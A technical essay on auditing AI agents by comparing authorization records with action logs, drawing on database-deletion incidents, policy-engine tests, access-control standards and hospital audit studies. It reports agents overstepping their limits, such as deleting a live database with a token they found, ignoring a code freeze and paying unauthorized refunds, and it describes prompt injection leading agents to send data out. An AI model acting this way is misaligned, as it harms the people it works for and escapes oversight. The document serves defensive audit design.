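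*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that by 1 October AISI had tightened internet controls, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs its tests. AISI had paused its riskiest tests in the meantime. These changes cover both records, but AISI can't repeat the events of July to show which changes would have been enough.

A more detailed log would not have saved either database. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, too little time for a person reading a live log to react. Lemkin's freeze needed a program to enforce it, for example by withdrawing the agent's permission to change live data until he lifted the freeze. After the incident, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced a related change that automatically separates development databases from live ones.

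In the PocketOS case, the deletion would have failed if the token had been limited to web domains. Railway's first remedy was to delay all deletions by 48 hours, including those made through its API. The delay gives the owner time to notice and undo a mistake, but it does not check whether the requester was entitled to delete anything.

Better authorization records and better action logs could both have helped in the Exchange Online case. The Review Board describes a design at Google in which the company gives many credentials an identifier when it issues them and stores the identifier in a database, so it can later check whether it issued a credential that somebody presents. With a complete list of this kind, Microsoft could have rejected the forged tokens even though the signature was genuine. Wider access to the mailbox log would have given other victims a chance to notice the intrusion,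 though it would not have stopped it.

Microsoft never established how the intruders got the key, and in September 2023 it said its retention policies had left it without logs that could show the theft. A list of issued tokens wouldn't have shown how they got it either. Such a list also wouldn't have stopped the agent at PocketOS, because Railway had issued the token that the agent found.

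## Failures that joining the two records can hide

The State Department discovered the Exchange Online intrusion because its mailbox log did not depend on the checks that the forged tokens had passed. An operator can keep every entry and still lose the ability to check the authorization record against the action log, either by using one in place of the other or by producing both from the same source. This can happen in at least six ways. Shaw has measured the first in detail. There is less evidence for the other five, and it comes from product manuals, experiments on related problems, and arguments.

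### Reading a decision as an action

Suppose the shop keeps a single table of refunds, and the policy engine adds a row whenever it permits a call. An accountant who totals the table counts every permitted refund as paid, including any that failed between the decision and the payment.

Shaw measured how large this gap can get in Oathpost, a policy engine Shaw built. Oathpost saves each decision to a hash-chained log before it answers, and if it can't save the decision, it returns an error. Shaw ran 70 tests of 75 seconds each, at 30 requests per second. Five tests had no fault, and in each of the other 65 Shaw caused one of 13 kinds of fault, such as a crashed database, a broken network connection or full storage. A separate program then compared the log with the client's list of the answers it had received.

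| What the client received | Requests | Found in the log as decisions |
|---|---|---|
| A decision | 125,112 | 125,112 |
| An error | 29,166 | 1 |
| No answer | 1,668 | 287 |

Every decision that reached the client was recorded exactly once. But 4,548 of them arrived after two seconds, when Oathpost's client software stops waiting. These and the 288 in the last two rows make up about 3.9% of the recorded decisions, and a fail-closed client would not have run the calls they were for. The faults caused these entries, since the five runs without a fault produced none.

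These errors are the safer kind, because the log lists calls that did not run but doesn't omit calls that did. They could still mislead the shop. If a customer complained that her refund never arrived, staff might tell her that the refund is in the log.

Shaw also checked that the comparison program could detect a missing record. In five more runs, Shaw changed a setting so that the database reported each entry as saved before it had reached the disk, and then crashed the database. Seven decisions that clients had already received disappeared from the log, at least one in each run. Every chain still passed verification because the lost entries were the newest ones, so the loss could be detected only from the client's list.

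A further test used Oathpost's client software to make 17,810 calls, some of them during a crash. No fail-closed call ran without a recorded permission. But 65 calls by fail-open clients appeared in the records twice. In each case, the client stopped waiting for a decision, ran the call and recorded that it had no decision. The engine then recorded a decision for the same call. Both entries were accurate, but anyone counting supervised and unsupervised calls would include these 65 in both totals.

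Saving each decision before answering took about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load. One customer organization could get a median of 58.5 decisions per second with 99% of answers arriving within half a second, though the rate ranged from 19.4 to 63.9 over five repetitions. Entries must join a chain one at a time, so extra writers on the same chain barely raised the rate. Four organizations with separate chains completed about 3.1 times as many decisions as one. When Shaw added a tenth of a second to every exchange with the database, the rate fell to about one decision per second.

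The shop will never need to process 58 refunds a second, but a company that checks every tool call by thousands of agents might need that many checks a second. The company would gain little by switching to the riskier database setting, which raised the median only to 59.6 a second.

Shaw suggests two remedies but has not tested either. The client could send its deadline with the request, so that the engine refuses to decide once the deadline has passed. A client that runs a call without a decision could also name the decision it stopped waiting for. More simply, the shop could mark a refund as paid in its accounts only when the payment system returns a reference such as P-3391.

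All the tests ran on one laptop, and Shaw wrote both the engine and the program that checked it. The tests did not cover power failures or a dishonest operator. The number of late answers would probably differ on other hardware, but an auditor still couldn't treat a decision as an action, because a connection can always fail after the engine has saved its decision and before the client receives it.

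### Writing permissions from the log

Writing a precise policy is slow. *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs* (2014) proposed an algorithm that drafts one from a log of past actions. It suits organizations whose rules are buried in a program or have never been enforced by a computer, because the log may be the best evidence of what those rules are. But a log also contains actions that nobody should have taken.

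On 2 November, the shop's agent paid 275 dollars without a grant and 510 dollars on a grant for 150. If the shop derived a limit from the processor's statement for that day, the lowest limit that covered every refund would be 510 dollars. Both violations would then be permitted. An auditor who checked the same day against the new policy would find nothing wrong, and she would have found nothing wrong whatever the agent had done. If L is the set of logged actions and P(L) is a policy built to permit all of them, then for every L

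L \ P(L) = ∅

A check that can't fail gives no information when it passes.

SELinux, a security system for Linux, blocks operations that its policy does not permit. The manual *audit2allow* describes an SELinux tool that scans the log for blocked operations and writes rules that might have allowed them. If an agent kept attempting a forbidden operation, the tool could therefore write a rule permitting it. The manual warns administrators against "blindly implementing the sometimes broad changes" that the tool recommends. Red Hat's *Allowing Access* tells them to try other fixes first.

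Amazon's cloud service, AWS, offers a tool that drafts access policies mainly from past activity. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation*, the tool reads up to 90 days of activity and drafts a policy containing the permissions that a user or role used. AWS describes this as a way to grant only the permissions that are "required". But the draft can be too broad, because a user or role may have used permissions that the work didn't require. It can also be too narrow, because 90 days of activity may not include a permission needed once a year for the annual accounts.

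The tool is still useful, because the draft often replaces a policy that permitted far more. AWS includes a step for reviewing and editing the draft, and tells customers not to use policy generation for auditing.

Coding agents can turn a single approval into a lasting permission. When Claude Code asks to run the command `npm test`, the user can choose not to be asked again for `npm test *`, where the asterisk stands for any text. According to Anthropic, this rule then applies to future sessions anywhere in the same repository. Approving several commands joined together can save up to five rules. Claude Code offers the option only when the prompt can show everything the new rule would allow. This helps, but the user still has to predict what might replace the asterisk.

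Claude Code can also draw on many past sessions. Anthropic's *Commands* describes a feature that scans transcripts for common read-only calls and adds them to a list of permitted calls. Another feature drafts a list of destinations for auto mode's classifier to trust. According to Anthropic, it uses sources such as the project's files and the servers, storage locations and command names in Claude's recent commands, but never the user's messages. The draft could therefore include a server that the agent chose to contact, even though the feature had not used the messages that might show whether the user wanted this. The user accepts or discards the whole draft and can edit it afterwards.

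In experiments for *The Next 700 Policy Miners* (2019), some logs contained barely 7% of all possible requests, so an administrator had to decide how the policy mined from them should treat the rest. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) assumes that every such policy needs human revision. Neither the figure nor the assumption shows how often past overreach becomes permitted. The closest measurement is the experiment on agents' memories, in which a model often turned the agent's own log lines into permission records. For SELinux and AWS, the danger follows from how the tools work, but its frequency is unknown.

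A better test of a permission is whether the task fails without it. *Aletheia* (2026) applies this test to permissions requested in the instruction files of code repositories. It removes a permission in a sandbox, has the agent attempt a coding task, and checks the resulting program without relying on the agent's claim that it succeeded. If the program is correct, the instruction containing the request is suspicious. Other tasks may still need the permission, so the shop would have to test a range of complaints before concluding that its agent doesn't need permission for refunds above 100 dollars.

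If the shop adopts a rule drafted from a log, it should record who approved the rule and the day it took effect, and judge refunds made before that day by the earlier rule. A later prohibition has to override the rule. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) lists an old "always allow" that overrides a newer prohibition among the failures developers should test for. The harness it describes did not yet meet the requirement to decide prohibitions before everything else. Claude Code checks its prohibitions before its permissions, so a narrow permission can't create an exception to a broad ban.

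### Letting the policy decide what to log

SELinux policies contain "dontaudit" rules, which leave an operation blocked but stop the system from logging the refusal. Red Hat's *Fixing Problems* explains that programs often probe for more access than they need, and that logging every harmless attempt would fill the log. According to Gentoo Wiki, policy developers use these rules for refusals they believe are cosmetic. The *audit2allow* tool can also generate the rules from logged refusals, which keeps similar refusals from being logged later.

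If the developers are wrong about which refusals are harmless, the log won't contain the entries that would reveal the mistake. Walsh (2012), in *Permission denied to cgi-script when enforcing selinux on RHEL6*, quotes Jason Tibbitts, a user who had trouble with scripts on a web server. SELinux had blocked them, but dontaudit rules hid all the relevant log entries, so the scripts failed without explanation. That was only a malfunction, but if the shop's gateway hid refused requests for customers' addresses, an agent following a planted instruction could request hundreds of them without anyone noticing.

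Some operators do the reverse and log only refusals because they assume permitted actions need no attention. Such a log contains no evidence that valid permissions were misused, since that misuse consists entirely of permitted actions. In the shop, forty refunds of 99 dollars would leave no entries. A log of refused tokens would also not have included the emails that the intruders read in Exchange Online.

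A list of refusals can be incomplete. Claude Code keeps a "Recently denied" list of actions that auto mode's classifier blocked. According to Anthropic, if the classifier fails to produce a verdict, Claude Code blocks the action but does not add it to the list. The blocked call still appears in the conversation, but a reviewer who reads only the list would undercount the blocked actions.

SELinux administrators can turn off all dontaudit rules with one command. The Fedora Project's *Reduce the amount of "dontaudit" rules pertaining to unlabeled_t* describes leaving them off for long periods as impractical because the log fills with harmless refusals. It proposes cutting back the rules for one type of object instead.

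The shop could choose what to log by the kind of action, regardless of the verdict, and record every refund, address change and request for customer data. A reviewer could filter the entries later. For refusals too common to store in full, an hourly count would take almost no space and would still show a sudden rise. The manuals explain how these rules work, and Tibbitts's case shows that the rules can hide something relevant, but neither shows how often this happens.

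### Producing both records in one place

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system designed to produce each permission and its record together. AgentCap checks each tool call against a policy and, if the call passes, issues a signed token that permits it for a short time. The same branch of the code writes the audit record, using the same agent, permission, declared purpose and reason. AgentCap also puts the record's number into the token before signing it.

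If logging is a separate step, a programmer can forget it somewhere and leave a decision unrecorded. Code that reconstructs the details afterwards can also name the wrong agent or outcome. Making and logging the decision in the same branch of code is meant to prevent both problems.

When the same branch of code produces both the permission and the record, one mistake can affect both in the same way. Suppose the agent requests a refund in cents, and a bug in the shop's gateway converts cents to dollars by dividing by 1,000 instead of 100. The gateway checks the converted amount but forwards the original call.

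| Where the amount appears | Amount |
|---|---|
| The agent's call | 51,000 cents |
| The policy decision | 51 dollars, permitted |
| The audit record | 51 dollars, permitted |
| The processor's statement | 510 dollars |

The decision and the audit record match, so comparing them does not reveal the bug. The comparison might have revealed it if separate code had read the amount for the log. The processor's statement reveals it either way, because the processor recorded the amount it paid.

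Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao do not report testing this kind of fault, and their security guarantee assumes that the policy engine and gateway work correctly. With GPT-4o, AgentCap reduced the share of attacks that succeeded on one benchmark from 45.63% to 5.09%. Some of the remaining attacks exposed a related problem: they worked because the policy had not marked a field as untrusted or an argument as sensitive. AgentCap would have correctly recorded those calls as authorized under the policy, so the record would not have helped in finding the attacks.

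The evidence that a shared fault is dangerous is mostly argument. The hash-chain experiment by Dai and colleagues comes close to measuring the danger, because one program wrote both the false records and their hashes.

Shaw's engine evaluates every policy with two different programs and returns no decision if their results differ on any rule. This would catch a bug in one evaluator, but both evaluators would accept the refund above if they received 51 dollars as the amount. The shop can keep AgentCap's shared branch, which makes decision records more reliable, as long as it also compares the amounts with a source that doesn't depend on the gateway's conversion.

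### Judging refunds one at a time

Suppose the agent refunds 90 dollars on order 5561 five times in one afternoon, and the shop's combined record stores a verdict next to each payment.

| Refund | Amount in dollars | Verdict under the 100-dollar limit | Total paid on the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | Permitted | 90 |
| 2 | 90 | Permitted | 180 |
| 3 | 90 | Permitted | 270 |
| 4 | 90 | Permitted | 360 |
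| 5 | 90 | Permitted | 450 |

Every verdict is correct, and a reviewer who searches for violations will find none, but the customer has received 450 dollars without a grant. The last column shows the problem, but a record with one verdict per action does not need that column.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* reviews 89 sources and identifies limiting the combined effect of actions as one of the two main unresolved gaps. That effect is not always the sum of the actions' separate effects. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has private data, reads untrusted text and can send messages to outsiders. Each of these may be acceptable alone, but when they are combined, an instruction planted in the text can make the agent send the data out. Policy systems may attach reasons and risk labels to a request, but these describe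 only that request.

AgentCap prevents an agent from holding certain combinations of permissions in the same session. A second program examines the policy before anyone uses it. For a customer-service policy with eight permissions, it checked all 28 pairs, found that the policy prohibited six, and confirmed that no remaining pair gave an agent both access to sensitive data and a way to send it out. It also found that the policy's conditions made it impossible to obtain permission to delete a customer.

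This does not solve the problem of the five refunds. AgentCap can limit the number of calls on each token, but its policy language has no field for a running total of money, and none of its conditions for issuing a new token depends on the amounts paid under earlier ones. Five refunds of 90 dollars could each get their own token, unless something else about them lowered the agent's trust score.

A limit on the total refunded for each order would stop the second refund, but the engine needs a record of the first. Shaw's engine kept its counters in a separate store. When that store failed, the engine refused requests from fail-closed agents under enforced rules. For agents whose rule violations it only recorded, it continued with the counters treated as zero. If the shop's engine did this after the fourth refund, it would treat the fifth as the first. Shaw's engine marked the affected rules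 "not evaluated" rather than passed in 2,118 entries, so an auditor would know which decisions to recheck.

The auditor also has to choose which totals to check. Five refunds to one customer on five orders would pass a per-order limit, so she should also total refunds by customer and by day. Nobody has established how often agents exceed a sensible total through individually permitted actions, but the experiment by Hossain and colleagues shows that people often miss the combined effect of several steps.

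### Judging old actions by new rules

A verdict also depends on which version of the policy the auditor uses. Suppose the shop raises its limit from 100 to 300 dollars on 9 November for the Christmas season, and lowers it to 50 dollars in January.

| Refund paid on 2 November without a grant | Limit on that day (100) | Limit in December (300) | Limit in January (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 275 dollars | Violation | Permitted | Violation |
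| 80 dollars | Permitted | Permitted | Violation |

An auditor who judges a past refund by the current policy can clear one that broke the rules in force at the time, or fault one that complied. This mistake is easy to make with a combined record if its software recalculates the "permitted" field whenever the policy changes, because that overwrites the original verdict.

The correct verdict on an action a, taken at time t, is

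verdict(a) = φ_v(t)(a)

where v(t) is the version of the policy in force at time t, and φ_v(t) is the rule in that version. This is a matter of definition and needs no experiment, although nobody seems to have measured how often auditors get it wrong.

To apply the right version of the policy, the auditor needs to know which one the engine used. Shaw's engine stores the policy version with every decision, along with the input and the result of each rule. The auditor can then run the old rule again on the same input, provided the shop has kept the old rule's text and not overwritten it.

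The time of an action may not be precise enough to identify which version of the permission rules applied. Anthropic says that when a user changes a permission rule in Claude Code while the agent is working, the change takes effect from the agent's next tool call. In earlier releases, it took effect only after the agent had finished its turn. Two calls a few seconds apart can therefore fall under different rules, so each call's entry needs to include the version number of the rules that applied to it.

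Applying a new rule to old actions is still a good way to test the rule before adopting it. If the shop applies the 50-dollar limit to November's refunds, it can estimate how many requests Marsh would have had to answer. It should store those results separately from the audit so that nobody later mistakes them for violations.

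## What security and audit practice shows about keeping them separate

Keeping the two records separate would prevent many of these failures. An operator can separate them in four ways, each of which protects against a different problem.

### Four kinds of separation

| What the operator separates | At the shop | Problem it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Content | "Permitted" and "paid" are different fields or entries | An accountant counts a permitted refund as paid |
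| Storage | The grants are on one server and the log is on another | An intruder who controls one server rewrites both records |
| Software | One program records the grant and another records the payment | A single bug puts the same wrong amount in both records |
| People | Marsh manages the permissions and a colleague manages the log | Somebody raises a limit, misuses it and deletes the evidence |

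A system can have one of these kinds of separation without the others. Log entry L-80412 separates content, because it has one field for the outcome of the refund and another for the grant. But the harness writes both fields, so a fault in the harness can affect both. Appointing a second administrator or copying the entries to a second server wouldn't prevent that.

Separate fields in one file are therefore enough to stop a reader from confusing permission with payment, but they don't protect the shop from an intruder, a shared bug or a dishonest administrator.

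### Rules for administrators and logs

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls*, the catalogue that contains AU-3, covers separation mostly as a matter of people and storage. Its control AC-5 requires an organization to document which duties need different people and to set access rights accordingly. One of its examples, which concerns the two records directly, is ensuring that "security personnel who administer access control functions do not also administer audit ..." (quoted in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*).

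Different people should manage the authorization record and the action log because people can abuse privileges they legitimately hold. If Marsh managed both, she could raise the agent's refund limit to 1,000 dollars, have it refund 900 to a friend, restore the limit and delete the entries. If a colleague managed the log, she would need that colleague's help to hide the refund.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, applies to organizations that handle payment cards. It covers permission in Requirement 7 and logging in Requirement 10. Its advice on access control includes almost the same sentence about administrators. In both documents the sentence appears in explanatory text, so it is weaker than a requirement.

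Other rules protect the logs themselves. WithPCI's *10.2.1.3 Audit logs capture all access to audit logs* and *10.3.2 Audit log files are protected to prevent modifications by individuals* give the reasons for the two PCI DSS rules below.

| Rule | What it requires | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AC-6(9) | Log the use of privileged functions | Staff and intruders can both misuse privileged accounts |
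| NIST AU-9(2) | Store the log on a different system from the one it covers | An intruder who takes over the system doesn't also get its log |
| NIST AU-9(4) | Let only some privileged users manage logging | People under audit could stop the logging or change the entries |
| PCI DSS 10.2.1.3 | Log all access to the logs | Investigators can trace tampering to an account |
| PCI DSS 10.3.2 | Stop individuals from changing log files | Intruders often try to edit logs to hide what they did |

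Under AC-6(9), a change to the authorization record needs a log entry. NIST lists altering security controls as an example of a privileged function, and raising a refund limit alters such a control. An auditor could also use the entry to see which limit applied on which day.

Not all of these rules apply to every system. CSF Tools' *AU-9(4): Access by Subset of Privileged Users* lists that control in NIST's baselines for moderate- and high-impact systems, but not for low-impact ones. The catalogue's latest release, from August 2025, focuses on software updates and patches (NIST, 2025).

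An agent with too broad a credential can defeat the separation of duties between people. If the shop's agent uses an administrator account that can edit both the policy file and the log, it can do both Marsh's job and her colleague's, even though they may have divided their duties. Some of PCI DSS's access rules cover accounts that programs use, so the shop should check the agent's account as it would an employee's.

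None of the rules in the table requires a different program to write the log. NIST does define independence in terms of software in a control on programs that filter information passing between networks, where independent filters must use different code and supporting libraries. The same test would suit records of permission and payment.

The standards give reasons for their rules, but no measurements of how much fraud or error the rules prevent.

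### Clark and Wilson's fictitious supplier

David Clark and David Wilson wrote the best-known account of separation of duties in computing, *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They observed that military rules mostly protect secrets, while businesses worry more about fraud and error in their accounts.

"A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies" uses the example of a purchase, which involves authorizing the order, recording the delivery, recording the invoice and authorizing the payment. If one person can do all four, she can order from a company that doesn't exist, record a delivery that never came and send the money. The books would still balance, but they would list goods that aren't in the warehouse.

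A computer usually can't check its records against what is in the warehouse. Clark and Wilson's solution is to assign different steps to different people, so that false entries agree only if those people conspire. An auditor of the shop's agent wants the processor's statement for the same reason. If the harness records a made-up grant number and a made-up payment, its entries can still agree perfectly.

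Clark and Wilson turned the idea into rules for a computer system. The system keeps a list of permitted combinations, each with three parts:

(user, program, data)

For the shop, one combination could be the support agent, the refund function and the refund account. Users can change important data only through programs that someone has certified as correct. Someone must also certify that the list separates duties properly. Anyone who can certify a program, and so decide who may run it, must not be able to run it. The shop's access matrix breaks this last rule because Marsh owns the refund function and may also call it.

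Another rule requires every certified program to record enough detail in an append-only log for someone to reconstruct the operation. Clark and Wilson therefore divide duties among people and protect stored entries, but they let the program that performs a transaction also log it, relying on certification to catch its bugs beforehand. The shop could certify a short refund function this way, but not a language model that decides which refunds to make. The agent therefore belongs in the list as a user, and the certified function should write the log entry.

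An organization can separate duties without following this scheme exactly. Nash and Poland examined a widely used commercial product for protecting financial transactions that had a sensible policy, including separation of duty, but failed Clark and Wilson's rules. They also described a real commercial policy with *dynamic* separation of duty, where what a person may do depends on what she has already done. Under such a policy, the shop could let Marsh approve any large refund except one she requested herself. An auditor learns more by asking whether one person or program could complete a fraud alone than by checking the shop against a single model.

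### Hospitals that allow access first and review it later

Clark and Wilson's system blocks any combination that isn't on its list. In a hospital, that can be dangerous, because a nurse may need the record of an unconscious patient who isn't assigned to her, and she can't wait for an administrator. Many hospitals therefore let staff override a block by giving a reason. This is called *break-glass* access, after the pane over a fire alarm. The hospital's system logs each override for later review.

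Dean Povey described the general approach in *Optimistic Security* (1999). An optimistic system allows requests on the assumption that most are legitimate. Administrators then look for unreasonable ones, undo their effects and punish whoever was responsible. Povey thought this suitable where the risk of misuse and the burden of recovery are low compared with the harm of refusing access. The system also has to identify its users and record enough about their actions for someone to reverse them.

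The shop has a weaker case for an override than a hospital does, because delaying a refund until Marsh returns from lunch does little harm. The shop also has no penalty for its agent comparable to the threat of dismissal, which gives a nurse a reason not to look up her neighbour. An override for reading customers' data would fail Povey's test of recovery, because nobody can reverse a disclosure. Hospitals accept irreversible disclosures because a patient may otherwise die.

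In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (2006), Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg studied how often staff at hospitals in central Norway used an override. Staff used it more than 295,000 times in one month. About 43% of the users in the log used the override at least once, and they opened the records of about 54% of the patients this way. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that overrides were too common to count as exceptions, and that there were too many to audit.

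A simple calculation shows why frequent overrides are so hard to review. Let m be the share of all accesses that are misuse, and let o be the share that use the override. If all misuse goes through the override, the share of overrides that are misuse is

m / o

Suppose one access in 10,000 is misuse and a reviewer has time to check 200 overrides, chosen at random.

| Share of accesses that use the override | Overrides that are misuse | Cases she can expect to find |
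|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 2 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 1 in 5,000 | 0.04 |

The misuse is the same in each row, but the override is less and less useful to a reviewer deciding where to look. The authorization record also no longer describes what staff may normally do. If half of all accesses need an exception, the permissions are probably wrong.

Røstad and Edsberg suggested using the reasons staff had typed to work out which ordinary tasks the permissions should cover, leaving the override for rare cases. Someone has to judge each reason first, as with any policy drafted from a log. Similarly, if the shop's agent asked Marsh for an exception on half of all refunds, she would do better to reconsider the 100-dollar limit than to keep approving exceptions.

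### Explaining accesses from other records

In *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011), Daniel Fabbri and Kristen LeFevre presented a way to reduce the work of reviewing access logs. They noticed that a hospital's other data often shows why someone opened a record. For example, Alice's appointment with Dr. Dave explains why he looked at her file. Their software finds such patterns and applies them to the whole log. It also identifies which employees form teams, since a nurse may open a file because a doctor on her team is treating the patient.

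The method explained over 94% of accesses in data from the University of Michigan Health System. In a log of a million accesses, that would leave fewer than 60,000 for other checks. These are still too many to read one by one, but a reviewer could sort them further, for example by looking first at those involving patients who are also employees.

Explaining an access does not show that it was authorized. Dr. Dave may have an appointment with Alice and still read notes unrelated to it. One of the patterns was that the same employee had opened the file before, which would also explain a repeat access by someone who had no good reason to open the file the first time. Because the software looks for patterns that explain many accesses, it could also treat an improper practice as an explanation if the practice was common enough.

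The shop could use the carrier's delivery records in the same way. If the carrier recorded a parcel as late, that explains a refund for lateness, and Marsh could concentrate on the refunds that the records don't explain. But this works only if the agent can't edit the delivery records, because otherwise it could change a delivery date to justify its own refund.

The hospital studies are good evidence that overrides can become routine and that large logs go unreviewed. But they concern people, who open records one at a time and know that a colleague may ask them why, so they don't show how often agents would use an override. An agent that can make thousands of calls a day could, however, fill a log much faster than a person could.

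### The case for one joined record

Fabbri and LeFevre could explain accesses only because they could link the log to appointments. Records that nobody can link are much less useful, which is the main argument for putting permission and action in one record.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* makes this argument about large companies, where several systems usually handle each action. The login service can identify the program that made a request, but may not have a record of who delegated the task to it. The database has a record of which file the agent read, but not of which rule allowed it. If each system keeps its own log, no single entry contains the whole decision.

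The architecture therefore has one component make each decision and start a single evidence record that includes the full chain of delegation. All records have the same fields, so an auditor can search them together. They also refer to one another, so an auditor with only some of them can tell which are missing.

Wang (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, starts from the variety of software that runs agents. The same action, such as publishing data outside the company, may be a typed command in one product, a tool call in another and a change of session state in a third. Wang proposes giving every action a portable certificate:

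C(a) = (E(a), Q_r(a), Q_h(a), P(a), I(a))

Here a is the action. E describes it and its authorization, Q_r holds receipts from the software that ran it, and Q_h holds receipts for human approvals. P contains what a reviewer needs to replay the decision, and I contains fingerprints or other protection against changes. For the refund on order 5527, E would include the $240 amount, Q_h would include Marsh's approval, and Q_r would include the gateway's reports from before and after the payment.

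The certificate also has to record whether the action ran and whether withholding approval could have stopped it. Some products report an action only after it has run, when a reviewer can no longer stop it.

Wang tested the system on 96 simulated runs, which came from 24 templates replayed across four types of agent software. It chose the right treatment every time, such as allowing an action or sending it for review, while a set of fixed rules was right in 58.3% of cases. But the certificates were often short of evidence. Wang measures this as

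ρ(a) = |expected receipts ∩ received receipts| / |expected receipts|

If the system expects four receipts for a refund and gets two, ρ is 0.5. In the test, ρ averaged 0.516, although every certificate counted as ready for replay. A joined record can therefore look complete when about half of the expected receipts are missing. Wang explains that the test deliberately included software that reports little, and the certificate at least shows that receipts are missing.

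These tests don't settle whether joined records work better than separate ones. Wang works for a company, Ond Holdings, and kept the test cases private. The five-plane architecture's developer ran a thousand synthetic workflows and found that an auditor with only some of the records could still reliably narrow down what had happened. Neither test compared the joined record with separate logs or measured how often real logs can't be matched.

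### Matching records without a shared writer

An auditor can get most of these benefits if several programs write their own entries with shared identifiers. The five-plane architecture already works partly like this. Each system that carries out a decision signs its own short report and includes an identifier from the main record. Other software then assembles the reports, and an auditor who has only the database's reports can still verify them.

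NIST's catalogue also allows log entries to stay in separate systems, provided the systems' clocks agree closely enough to put events in order. Control AU-12(1) calls for compiling entries from different components into one audit trail, but that trail may be "logical or physical". Another control, AU-7, requires that tools for summarizing logs leave the original entries unchanged.

These identifiers could link the records of the refund on order 5527:

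| Record | Who writes it | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Marsh's approval system | G-118 |
| Decision | Policy engine | Request 7716, G-118 |
| Log entry | Harness | Request 7716, G-118, P-3391 |
| Payment | Payment processor | P-3391 |

Only the harness's entry contains both 7716 and P-3391, so if the harness drops that entry, nothing directly connects the decision to the payment. The shop can fix this by having the gateway send the request number to the processor with each refund. The processor's record would then contain both numbers, and the auditor could match it to the decision without the harness's entry.

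A faulty harness could still attach G-118 to the wrong refund, so the auditor should match the order and the amount as well.

She also has to tell the matching software what to do with entries that have no match. On 2 November, the harness logged 50 refunds and the processor listed 52. A table that keeps only matching pairs would have 50 rows and leave out both unlogged refunds, including the 275 dollars that nobody had authorized, and a reader would have no hint that anything was missing. Keeping every entry would produce 52 rows, two of them with a blank where the log entry should be.

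The strongest arguments for integration concern what the auditor reads, while those for separation concern who writes the records. The shop can meet both needs by having software assemble the separate records into one table for the auditor and keeping the originals where neither the agent nor the harness can change them. Dai and colleagues' results with a second writer support this.

### Cost, unread logs and small organizations

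Storing separate records costs money, and comparing them takes time. Someone has to keep the identifiers consistent when a supplier changes its software, and adjust the matching rules until there are few enough false alarms to investigate. A shop with a few small refunds a week might reasonably decide that the payment processor's monthly statement is enough.

The Norwegian hospitals show that an organization catches little with a log it doesn't read, however well it protects the log. PCI DSS requires organizations to review their logs as well as keep them. The shop can do most of this review by automatically comparing its payments with the log and the permissions. Of the 52 payments on 2 November, 49 matched both, which left three to investigate: the two unlogged refunds and the 510-dollar payment on order 5541. The auditor should also check a few of the 49 by hand, in case the matching rules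 are wrong.

Small organizations may not have enough people to divide every duty. The PCI Security Standards Council accepts that one person may have several roles, but advises against giving anyone "end-to-end control of a process without an independent checkpoint". In one of its examples, a developer who is also an administrator uses a separate account with fewer rights for work on the live system. Separate accounts prevent accidents and make the log clearer, but they can't stop a dishonest person who has both passwords.

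NIST makes a similar allowance for assessments. If a small organization has to use assessors from its own management chain, it can have independent experts review their results. NIST also suggests requiring two people to approve the deletion of log entries, which takes much less work than having two people run the log.

If Marsh ran the shop with only one assistant, she could still get most of the protection. The payment processor already keeps its own record, which neither she nor the agent can edit. She could have the processor send each statement directly to the shop's outside bookkeeper, along with a list of every grant and change to the refund limit. The bookkeeper would need perhaps an hour a month to compare them, and should be the one to choose which refunds to check.
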